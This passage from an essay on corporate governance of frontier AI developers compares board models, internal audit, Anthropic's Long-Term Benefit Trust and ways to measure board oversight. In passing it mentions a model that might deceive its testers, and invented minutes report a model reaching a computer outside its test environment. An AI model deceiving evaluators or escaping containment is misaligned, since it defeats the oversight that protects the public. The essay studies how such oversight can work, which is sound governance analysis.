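The proposal depends on shareholders who are willing to choose directors, and Gilson and Gordon concede that large investment institutions are still reluctant to do so. A director who needs shareholders' votes to stay employed would also hesitate to block a profitable AI model because of its risks. Antitrust law would make it hard for a director to sit on the boards of several AI developers, so the other four seats might be at companies such as airlines or chemical manufacturers, where the director could at least learn how other dangerous industries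 handle safety.

### What Board 3.0 would add

Gilson and Gordon think some companies have outgrown the monitoring board. Between 1976 and 2017, the bank now called JPMorgan Chase grew from 9,662 employees to 252,539, while its board shrank from 24 directors to about 12. The number of employees per director rose from roughly 400 to 21,000. Adding directors makes a board unwieldy, and adding committees can leave the directors on each one unaware of what the others know.

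Anthropic had about 430 employees per board seat in May 2026, roughly the same ratio as the bank had in 1976. Opacity is a bigger problem for an AI developer than size. Gilson and Gordon expect their model to be most worthwhile where a business is opaque or complex, and where its failure would hurt the wider economy.

They argue that ordinary directors are short of resources and motivation as well as information. Boards have no easy way to commission a detailed study of one part of the business. A director who does superb work earns no more the following year, and one near the end of a distinguished career has more to lose from embarrassment than to gain from success.

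The remedy comes from private equity firms, which buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. The board of such a company rarely has more than six members. One or two helped plan the purchase. One or two more, known as operators, monitor how managers carry out the strategy. The others are the chief executive and an outsider who knows the industry. An operator sets the agenda, talks often with the chief executive and the managers one level down, and can call on the private equity firm's analysts, who have access to the company's data. The board sometimes meets weekly. It can dismiss the chief executive, and the members from the private equity firm have a large part of their money and careers at stake.

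A company that adopted Board 3.0 would keep some ordinary directors for audit and other compliance work and add a few "empowered" directors. The empowered directors would form a strategy review committee, which would have its own office of analysts and could hire outside consultants. These directors would be in mid-career and earn most of their pay in long-term stock. Their terms would be limited, so they would have less time to grow close to managers and would need a good reputation to get their next job. In a 2020 revision, Gilson and Gordon stress that the model should stay optional. Managers might propose it to win investors' trust, directors might ask for it because they could not monitor the business, or an activist investor might demand it in a settlement.

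### How good the evidence is

The main evidence for the model is that the best private equity firms have earned high returns for a long time. This doesn't reveal much about boards, because these firms change a company's owner, its debt and its managers' pay at the same time as its directors. Gilson and Gordon accept that much of the early profit came from debt and the tax relief on interest, but argue that other companies have since copied those methods, so the boards probably help to explain the continuing success. That is plausible, but skill at choosing which companies to buy would explain it too. Looking only at the most successful firms also leaves out any whose boards worked just as hard and lost money.

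The difference in hours is also smaller than it appears. Gilson and Gordon estimate that a private equity firm's staff spend thousands of hours a year monitoring each company. Eleven outside directors at the usual 242 hours each would also spend thousands, 2,662 in total. The private equity firm seems to gain most from how it organises the time. A few people direct the work, analysts do much of it, and nobody has to brief eleven outsiders from scratch every quarter.

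No listed company seems to have adopted the whole design, but some have tried parts of it. Rock's favourite example at the Gilson and Gordon conference was the investment firm Trian, which bought 2.5% of the bank BNY Mellon in 2014 for $1.05 billion. One of its partners, Ed Garden, joined the board, supported by Trian's staff. When a hedge fund later demanded that the bank dismiss its chief executive, Trian defended the bank's strategy and the hedge fund failed to win over the other big shareholders. Rock and two co-authors looked for cases in which an investor of this kind had protected bad managers and found none. The example shows that investors will believe a director who has researched the company thoroughly, but not whether the director was right.

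Pershing Square Tontine Holdings came closer to a deliberate trial. It was a listed company formed only to make an acquisition, and its sponsor picked forceful, experienced directors and designed their pay to motivate them. Stephen Fraidin, a lawyer involved in the launch, told the conference that this would work very well. The company never completed an acquisition, and in 2022 it returned about $4 billion to its investors. Regulators' objections had stopped its main deal, so the outcome is weak evidence about the board.

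Fraidin pointed out that directors on ordinary boards become well informed during a merger because they hire their own bankers and lawyers and question them directly. A board could handle the release of a dangerous model the same way, without changing its members.

### Objections from practising directors

Several speakers at the Columbia conference had served on the boards of both public and private equity-owned companies, and they were less enthusiastic about private equity than the two professors. Yvonne Hao, who worked at a private equity firm, had seen private equity directors micromanage executives until they were demoralised. She had also seen directors read their email through a meeting because the company was hitting its targets. Gabrielle Sulzberger said that a private equity director plans the company's sale from the start and expects to leave within three or four years, whereas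 public company directors often serve for five or ten. This matters for AI because the harm from a reckless decision might come after the sale.

A board with two classes of director may also become divided. Les Brun, who chaired two listed companies, said that directors put on boards by activist investors arrive far better prepared than the other directors, because the investors have paid for consultants, accountants and lawyers. According to Fraidin, managers have opposed such directors partly because of this advantage. Fraidin once persuaded a company to ask the hedge funds to share their research with every director. An AI company's board could apply the same rule to a safety office, whose reports should go to every director even if only a few have time to question the people who wrote them.

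The objection that most worried Gordon was capture, that a director who spends long enough with managers may become too attached to them and their strategy to dismiss them. Rock described critics' objection to Goldberg's plan, that a fully staffed outsider either becomes an insider and duplicates the executives' work, or becomes a rival centre of power, leaving nobody sure who runs the company.

Fraidin replied that detailed knowledge of one company's failings had made it possible to get its chief executive replaced. Sandra Wijnberg, who chaired two audit committees, thought that well-informed directors ask better questions and can act faster in an emergency, provided they don't meddle. Rock observed that nobody expects managers to capture Warren Buffett when he joins a board, because he has so much money in the company. Gilson and Gordon's proposal to pay directors in stock relies on a similar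 incentive. But Buffett's stake gives him a reason to resist managers who waste his money, and no reason to resist a release that makes him richer at other people's risk.

Rock also doubted that paying for consultants would make an ordinary outside director like Garden, whose firm had invested its own money in the bank. If he is right, a dedicated staff can give directors the information they lack, but they may still not care enough to use it.

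### Hiring a firm to be the board

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson go further in *Outsourcing the Board* (2018), proposing that companies be allowed to hire a firm, or "board service provider", in place of individual directors. Such a firm could employ full-time specialists and spread their cost over many clients. Delaware law requires every director to be a natural person, so lawmakers would have to change that rule first.

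Gilson and Gordon agree about the problem but fear that the proposed solution would replace one conflict of interest with another. Managers would probably influence the choice of provider, as they do with auditors, and the provider would want to keep the contract. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after auditing Enron, as a warning. When a client disputed an accounting treatment, Andersen's national office could only advise the regional partner, who made the decision and whose pay depended on keeping the client.

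The conflict of interest would be worse in AI. A firm staffed by experienced model testers might know more than any current board, but it would have only a handful of possible clients. If four developers paid it equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a quarter. The firm would be meaningfully independent only if someone other than management chose and paid it.

### An internal audit unit

Internal audit, which tests risk controls and reports to the board, is a more ordinary remedy that most large companies outside AI already use. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starts from the problem that executives may tell part-time directors what they think the directors want to hear. In the usual arrangement, the teams that build a product manage its risks, specialist risk staff help and challenge them, and internal audit checks both groups. The head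 of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to the board on the size of the risk.

At the hypothetical developer whose new model scored 31% on a weak biology test, Schuett's auditors would first examine how the testers chose what to test, and would find out which tests other developers run. They would try to predict later results from earlier ones to learn how far the tests could be trusted. They would sit in on the discussion of the 31% score and challenge any interpretation that conveniently supported launching on schedule. If they had the skills, they would check whether the model could deceive its testers. They would also interview staff and read documents to see whether the company was really following its own safety framework or only completing the paperwork. The directors might still receive the 31% score, but with a warning that the testers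 had given the model no tools.

Employees could also bring their concerns to the auditors. An employee who has seen a worrying result may hesitate to tell an outsider, because the information is confidential and could itself be dangerous. Auditors work inside the company, so they can hear the details and take the concern to the board.

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better prevention of fraud, although well-run companies may simply be more likely to have a good audit unit. Schuett also acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that audits take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months. With several releases a quarter, auditors would probably do better to examine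 a developer's methods continuously than to review every model.

Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit unit, and the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 contained little about one. Listing on a stock exchange may not change this. The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies to have internal audit, but Nasdaq, whose rules Anthropic follows, does not. Internal auditors also mostly examine financial controls.

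### The Long-Term Benefit Trust as a partial trial

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest existing test of these ideas. Gilson and Gordon imagined a private equity firm holding a special class of stock that elected a majority of a company's directors. The trust similarly holds one share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the share has no economic value, as Kahn explains. Anthropic wanted the trust because the law allowed its directors to weigh the public interest but did not align their incentives with it. Since the trustees hold no equity either, as Anthropic (2026) noted, the trust addresses motivation, the same problem that Board 3.0 tries to solve with stock.

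The trustees' day-to-day powers are harder to determine. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain important board actions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block major decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Advance notice is a much weaker power than a veto, and outsiders would need to read the trust agreement to know which decisions each covers. In early October, loops wrote that the agreement was not public.

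The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so managers can't simply replace a difficult one. But they have been slow to use their main power, which is appointing directors. Their appointees first made up a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to a forum comment by the business ethics scholar Kingston. By early October they had not filled the seat that opened in May. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

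KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Their job is rather like the one Board 3.0 would give a strategy committee. They are not part of Anthropic's management, which is a good start, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would need expert help that does not come through the managers they oversee.

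Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust was meant to make directors independent, but it has also made it easier for a manager to influence who some of them are.

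The trust's power may also be conditional. The company's filing creates five classes of common stock, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one is for sale. loops found nothing in the charter in force before the listing that let shareholders override the trust, but presumed that the unpublished agreement did. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that treats the power of a supermajority of investors to end the trust as a key feature. This would fit Mowshowitz's view that founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

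Suppose ending the trust took 75% of all votes and the founders' 50.1% share of the general votes counted in full. They would need another 24.9%, which is half of the votes everyone else holds. If ending the trust took 85%, they would need 70% of those votes. Employees with valuable shares would be most willing to vote with the founders just after the trust had blocked something lucrative. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company eventually, once enough founders have left, but the most dangerous decisions may come before then.

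### An AI version and its cost

A frontier developer could combine the more useful parts of these proposals. Suppose it appoints three safety directors who each work half-time, about 1,000 hours a year, for a single five-year term. They have a staff of twelve whom only they can hire, pay or dismiss. Eight can rerun tests and read code, and the others are two investigators, a lawyer and an auditor. All the costs in the table are assumptions.

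| Item | People | Cost per person | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-time safety directors | 3 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Technical staff | 8 | $1 million | $8 million |
| Investigators, lawyer and auditor | 4 | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Computing power and outside tests | | | $10 million |
| Total | 15 | | $21.1 million |

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, or about $21.5 million a day. The office's annual cost would be about one day of that cash flow. If the technical staff each worked 1,800 hours a year and spent half that time on twelve releases, each release would get 600 hours of expert attention, compared with the roughly three hours an ordinary director has.

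Finding the eight technical people would be much harder than paying them. The company's research teams want the same skills, so the obvious next job for anyone in the office would be with the managers they had been checking. The board could make staff wait two years before taking such a job, but fewer good people would then apply. The staff would also need the right to see every test result and talk to any employee, which OpenAI has granted its embedded assessors only in part. The office should check the developer's safety work but not design it, to avoid becoming the rival management that Rock described.

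### What better directors would still want

Even this board could make bad decisions for the public if the company paid its directors as Board 3.0 suggests. Suppose a director holds $5 million of stock in a developer worth $200 billion. A new model would raise the company's value by 10%, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of harm to everyone else. Releasing it increases the expected value of the director's stock by $445,000 and the company's by $17.8 billion, but the expected harm to outsiders is $50 billion. A perfect briefing would not change this director's vote, because the director already knows the risk and still gains by approving the release.

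For AI safety, the limited motivation of ordinary directors may be partly a virtue. Gilson and Gordon suggest that fear of embarrassment may make directors better at compliance but too cautious about business risk. A retired executive who dreads a scandal may therefore be fairly good at deciding whether a dangerous model can wait a month, even if they are a poor judge of bold strategies.

Safety directors should therefore earn a fixed fee and hold no stock. That removes the reward for approving a release, but it doesn't give directors a reason to look for flaws, and one could collect $500,000 a year for five years without asking any difficult questions. Concern for their reputation might motivate them somewhat, as Gilson and Gordon hope it will for the directors they propose, but only if outsiders eventually learn what each director objected to and who turned out to be right.

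## How the quality of board oversight can be measured

Outsiders rarely learn what directors objected to, so they tend to judge a board by whether its company has had a disaster. This is a very weak test for severe AI risk. Suppose a developer with a good board has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and one with a bad board has a 2% chance. Someone who initially thinks a board is equally likely to be good or bad should be only 52% confident that it is good after five years without a catastrophe. Reaching 90% confidence would take about 145 years without one. A catastrophe in the first year would be stronger evidence, raising the chance that the board was bad to 80%, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

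A clean record can even make a board worse. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, assessed about 30 banks, insurers and pension funds in 2011 and 2012 and found that success sometimes left directors self-satisfied, with an illusion of control and less inclined to call one another to account (*Leading by example*). A useful measure therefore has to capture what directors do before anything goes wrong.

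### Boards that evaluate themselves

American boards mostly evaluate their own work. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rule, quoted in *Assessing Board Performance*, boards must evaluate themselves at least once a year to determine whether they and their committees "are functioning effectively", but they don't have to publish the result. A board can use a standard form, such as NACD's *Sample Board & Board Committee Self-Evaluation Form* (2007). According to an older law-firm article on Mondaq, Nasdaq has no similar requirement, though many of its listed companies evaluate their boards anyway. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, is subject to Nasdaq's rules, so its board apparently doesn't have to evaluate itself.

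Many directors have a low opinion of board assessments. The consulting firm PwC (2025) surveyed 600 directors of public companies (Governance Intelligence). Of these, 78% did not believe that their board's assessment gave a complete picture of its performance, and 51% thought their board was not sufficiently invested in the process (Financial Executives International). Fortune (2021) reported that 52% of directors in an earlier round of the same annual survey had called their assessments a "check the box" exercise.

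In the 2025 survey, 55% of directors said at least one colleague should be replaced, up from 47% in 2021. Directors apparently share criticisms with a survey firm that they won't share with one another, and PwC's *Board underperformance is at a breaking point* (2025) mentions collegiality and discomfort with hard conversations as barriers.

Executives can also rate their boards, but their ratings are hard to interpret. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41% of executives rated their board excellent or good, compared with 29% in 2021. The increase may mean that boards improved or that they became easier to work with. A safety committee that kept asking for more tests could easily get a low rating from the executives who had to run them.

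### Evaluators whom the board hires

Since 2010, companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies, have been expected under the UK Corporate Governance Code to have an external board evaluation at least every three years or explain why not. Nearly all of them comply. At the government's request, the Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body for company secretaries, studied how well this works. Its *Review of the effectiveness of independent board evaluation* (2021) explains that the board appoints the reviewer, sets the terms and decides what to do about the findings, and that the company pays.

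Sealy, Tilbury and Vinnicombe (2017), in *Leading Diversity in the Boardroom*, interviewed 11 experienced board evaluators. Their fees ranged from under £50,000 to well over £200,000. Some mostly reviewed procedures, while others watched how directors behaved. The chair chose the format with the company secretary and usually received a report on the board's dynamics. Some evaluators refused to work for a chair who would not let them read the board papers or watch a meeting, but others would compromise. A chair who doesn't want meetings observed can therefore probably find an evaluator who will accept that.

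The Institute could not reliably judge how good these evaluations were, and it found no evidence that any particular method indicated quality. In a 2018 survey, 85% of respondents were satisfied with their most recent external evaluation, but this is weak evidence of quality because the boards that commission evaluations are also the ones being evaluated. Medland pointed out in *Board Evaluation For Better Corporate Governance In The U.K* that the Institute had an interest of its own, since it sells board evaluations.

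Shareholders learn little about the results of board evaluations. In 2020, 46% of FTSE 350 companies outlined the outcome of their evaluation and their response. The accounting firm Grant Thornton (2025) found that only 12% convincingly showed how they had acted on theirs. The two figures probably reflect different standards, so they don't prove that disclosure has declined. A few evaluators also told the Institute that companies had not described the evaluators' views entirely accurately.

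Many of the people the Institute consulted did not want evaluators to certify boards. They feared that directors would be less open with an evaluator whose verdict would become public, and that shareholders would expect the evaluator to prevent future failures. These are reasonable arguments for a private review that helps directors improve, but the public cannot use a private review to decide whether to trust an AI developer's board.

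### Dutch supervisors in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank solved the problem of who chooses the evaluator by doing the evaluations itself. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010, with a team of experts in psychology, change management, business administration and law, according to Scholten (2015). By 2015 it had carried out 52 assessments.

De Nederlandsche Bank's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* describes a method in which supervisors choose one important decision, such as an acquisition, and trace how the board reached it. They read the minutes and papers, ask each director to complete a self-assessment, and interview directors and staff. Some directors have sent back a curriculum vitae instead of the self-assessment, or a letter saying they did not understand the questions.

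Two supervisors then watch a board meeting. They pay more attention to how directors talk than to the subject: how often each person speaks, whom the chair calls on, who actually leads the discussion, and whether the board merely approves decisions without debate. In one case, directors kept saying "respect" in their interviews. The supervisors asked each of them what it meant and concluded that the directors were still too polite to criticise one another plainly.

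The team accepts a conclusion only if several of these sources support it. Colleagues who did not take part, including some from another Dutch regulator, then challenge the findings. Finally, the team rates the board red, orange or green, depending on how urgently its behaviour has to change.

More than half of the boards had serious cultural problems. Typical problems were a dominant chief executive, docile colleagues, and informal decisions that made the official process irrelevant. In some cases the board had not properly considered the risks of a decision, and the institution lost money. Few institutions had deliberately organised critical discussion at the top, for example by appointing someone to argue the opposite case. Some boards changed their members after an assessment.

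The central bank chose institutions partly on the basis of risk, so these results don't show that most boards are bad. It also mainly studied management boards, which in the Netherlands are separate from the supervisory boards where non-executive directors sit. People may also behave differently when a supervisor is in the room. The chief executive of the insurer Aegon said its observed meeting had felt normal within minutes, but the central bank accepts that one meeting cannot support major conclusions.

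The method has two further limits for AI. Observers who study how directors talk could rate a board well for a lively, respectful argument about a worthless safety test. Individual institutions' ratings are also confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether boards with green ratings later did better than boards with red ones. De Nederlandsche Bank's belief that behaviour helps predict financial results is plausible, but that comparison would be the most direct test of it.

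An AI developer could invite such observers voluntarily, but it would matter a lot who chose them and who received their report.

### Anthropic's annual check on procedure

Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy specifies that this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

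Such a reviewer could check whether the directors received every quarterly update on possible breaches, and whether managers sent them the internal criticism of each Risk Report along with the report. This check is useful because a board can't act on criticism it never received. But a company could pass it even if no director had read the documents.

Procedure and substance are also hard to separate in the rule that sends arguments based on competitors to the board. A reviewer who finds no board approval has to read any such arguments and judge whether they really played only a minor role. A reviewer who just accepts the managers' answer will miss the most important breach, in which managers gave these arguments a larger role without the board's approval.

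Under its policy, Anthropic asks the experts who review Risk Reports to publish their findings, but it does not commit to publishing the findings of the compliance review. It is also unclear whether the conflict-of-interest rules for those experts apply to the compliance reviewer. Anthropic could make the compliance review much more useful by publishing the result and the reviewer's name.

### Seven measures and how to game them

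The Federal Reserve's five attributes of an effective board describe what directors should do, and scores for safety frameworks show what companies have promised. An outsider or regulator would also want to count directors' actions. Most of the evidence is already in minutes, board papers, calendars and incident logs. Such counting is possible, as researchers showed by classifying a year of Israeli board minutes by hand.

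| Measure | What a good record would show | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and meetings on safety | Time spent on severe risk, separate from revenue and strategy | Label product discussions as safety, or lengthen meetings that decide nothing |
| Options presented | At least two workable choices, including delay | Add options that nobody would choose |
| Information requested and received | Full answers that arrive before the vote | Ask easy questions, or bury the answer in a long file |
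| Decisions changed or delayed | Changes that follow from a director's objection | Propose too early a date, then concede the real one |
| Time from incident to board notice | Few days between the first staff record and the notice | Start the clock late, or avoid the word "incident" |
| Direct contact with safety staff | Private talks with staff whom the directors choose | Let managers pick or coach the staff |
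| Response to a planted test case | A director notices the problem and the board acts on it | Leak the plan, or learn to spot only familiar plants |

Directors' hours are the easiest measure of oversight to publish and probably the least informative. The *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), published by the FRC, the regulator that writes the UK's corporate governance code, covers 100 annual reports. The vast majority confirmed that every director had enough time, but some did not meaningfully explain how the board had reached that view. The best reports gave the minimum hours the company expected of directors and said whether directors' commitments had grown, and why. An AI developer could easily do the same for its safety committee.

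The time from an incident to the board's notice of it is harder to fake, provided it is measured from the first staff message or log entry. Anthropic's policy promises prompt notice of a serious breach once the company has substantiated it, so a slow investigation would not count as a delay. An assessor should report the longest wait as well as the typical one. If a board hears of nine incidents after one day and a tenth after 60 days, the median is one day, even though the tenth incident may have been the most serious.

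Directors could be tested with planted problems, just as a company's testers can be tested with planted faults. The board would agree in advance that an outsider may occasionally slip a problem into its papers, such as two contradictory results or an unexplained change in a test method. The outsider would reveal the problem before any decision took effect, because directors must not approve a real release on false information. An exercise about an imaginary model would be safer, but directors who know it is an exercise will read more carefully than usual.

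A few planted cases are weak evidence of how well a board oversees risk. With four a year, a board that has a 50% chance of noticing each one would still catch at least three in 31% of years. Results from several years, or from several boards given the same case, would be more convincing.

### Scoring a set of invented minutes

The following minutes are invented, as is the company. Its board met on 12 March for two hours.

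- *10 minutes.* The board approved the minutes of its last meeting.
- *35 minutes.* The head of safety presented a proposal to release Model K on 20 March. Director A asked why testers had given the model less time to attempt cyberattacks than its predecessor had in December. The head of safety promised an answer in writing. The board approved the release.
- *15 minutes.* The chief executive reported that on 9 February a model had reached a computer outside its test environment. Staff had fixed the cause two days later. The board noted the report.
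- *50 minutes.* The chief executive presented plans for a data centre.
- *10 minutes.* The outside directors met alone.

The board spent 50 of its 120 minutes on safety, or 42%, which looks respectable, but the other measures look worse. Managers offered a single option, and the board changed nothing. Director A made one request for information, and the board voted before receiving the answer. The board heard about the incident after 31 days, though staff had fixed it in two. The minutes record no private conversation between a director and anyone who worked on safety.

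Suppose an outsider had planted the shorter time limit as a test. Director A would have passed by noticing the change, which required only a comparison with December's paper, but the board would have failed because it went ahead without finding out whether the change mattered. An assessor should record both results, since the remedy would be a rule against voting while an important question is open, rather than a more capable director.

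Managers who learned how the assessor scored that meeting could get a much higher score in June without changing anything important. They could present three options for Model L: release it on 20 June, release it without safeguards, or cancel it. A director would ask a question that managers had suggested, with the answer already in the papers. The board would then delay the release by a week, to 27 June, the earliest date the engineers could meet. The record would show three options, a prompt answer and a delayed release, even though managers got the outcome they wanted.

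The assessor could uncover this by comparing the board paper with the engineers' schedule and by asking the director privately where the question came from. The Dutch practice of following one decision through several kinds of evidence is therefore worth copying. The assessor should also choose the decision afterwards, so managers don't know which records to tidy up.

Combining the measures into a single score would be a mistake, because a high number of hours could then offset a month's delay in telling the board about an incident. A developer could instead publish the separate figures once a year. Figures such as the number of questions still unanswered when the board voted, or the longest delay before it learned of an incident, would reveal no trade secrets. Someone whom management did not choose would need to check the figures, with access to the board's papers and to staff, because readers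 would otherwise have to rely on the company's own account.
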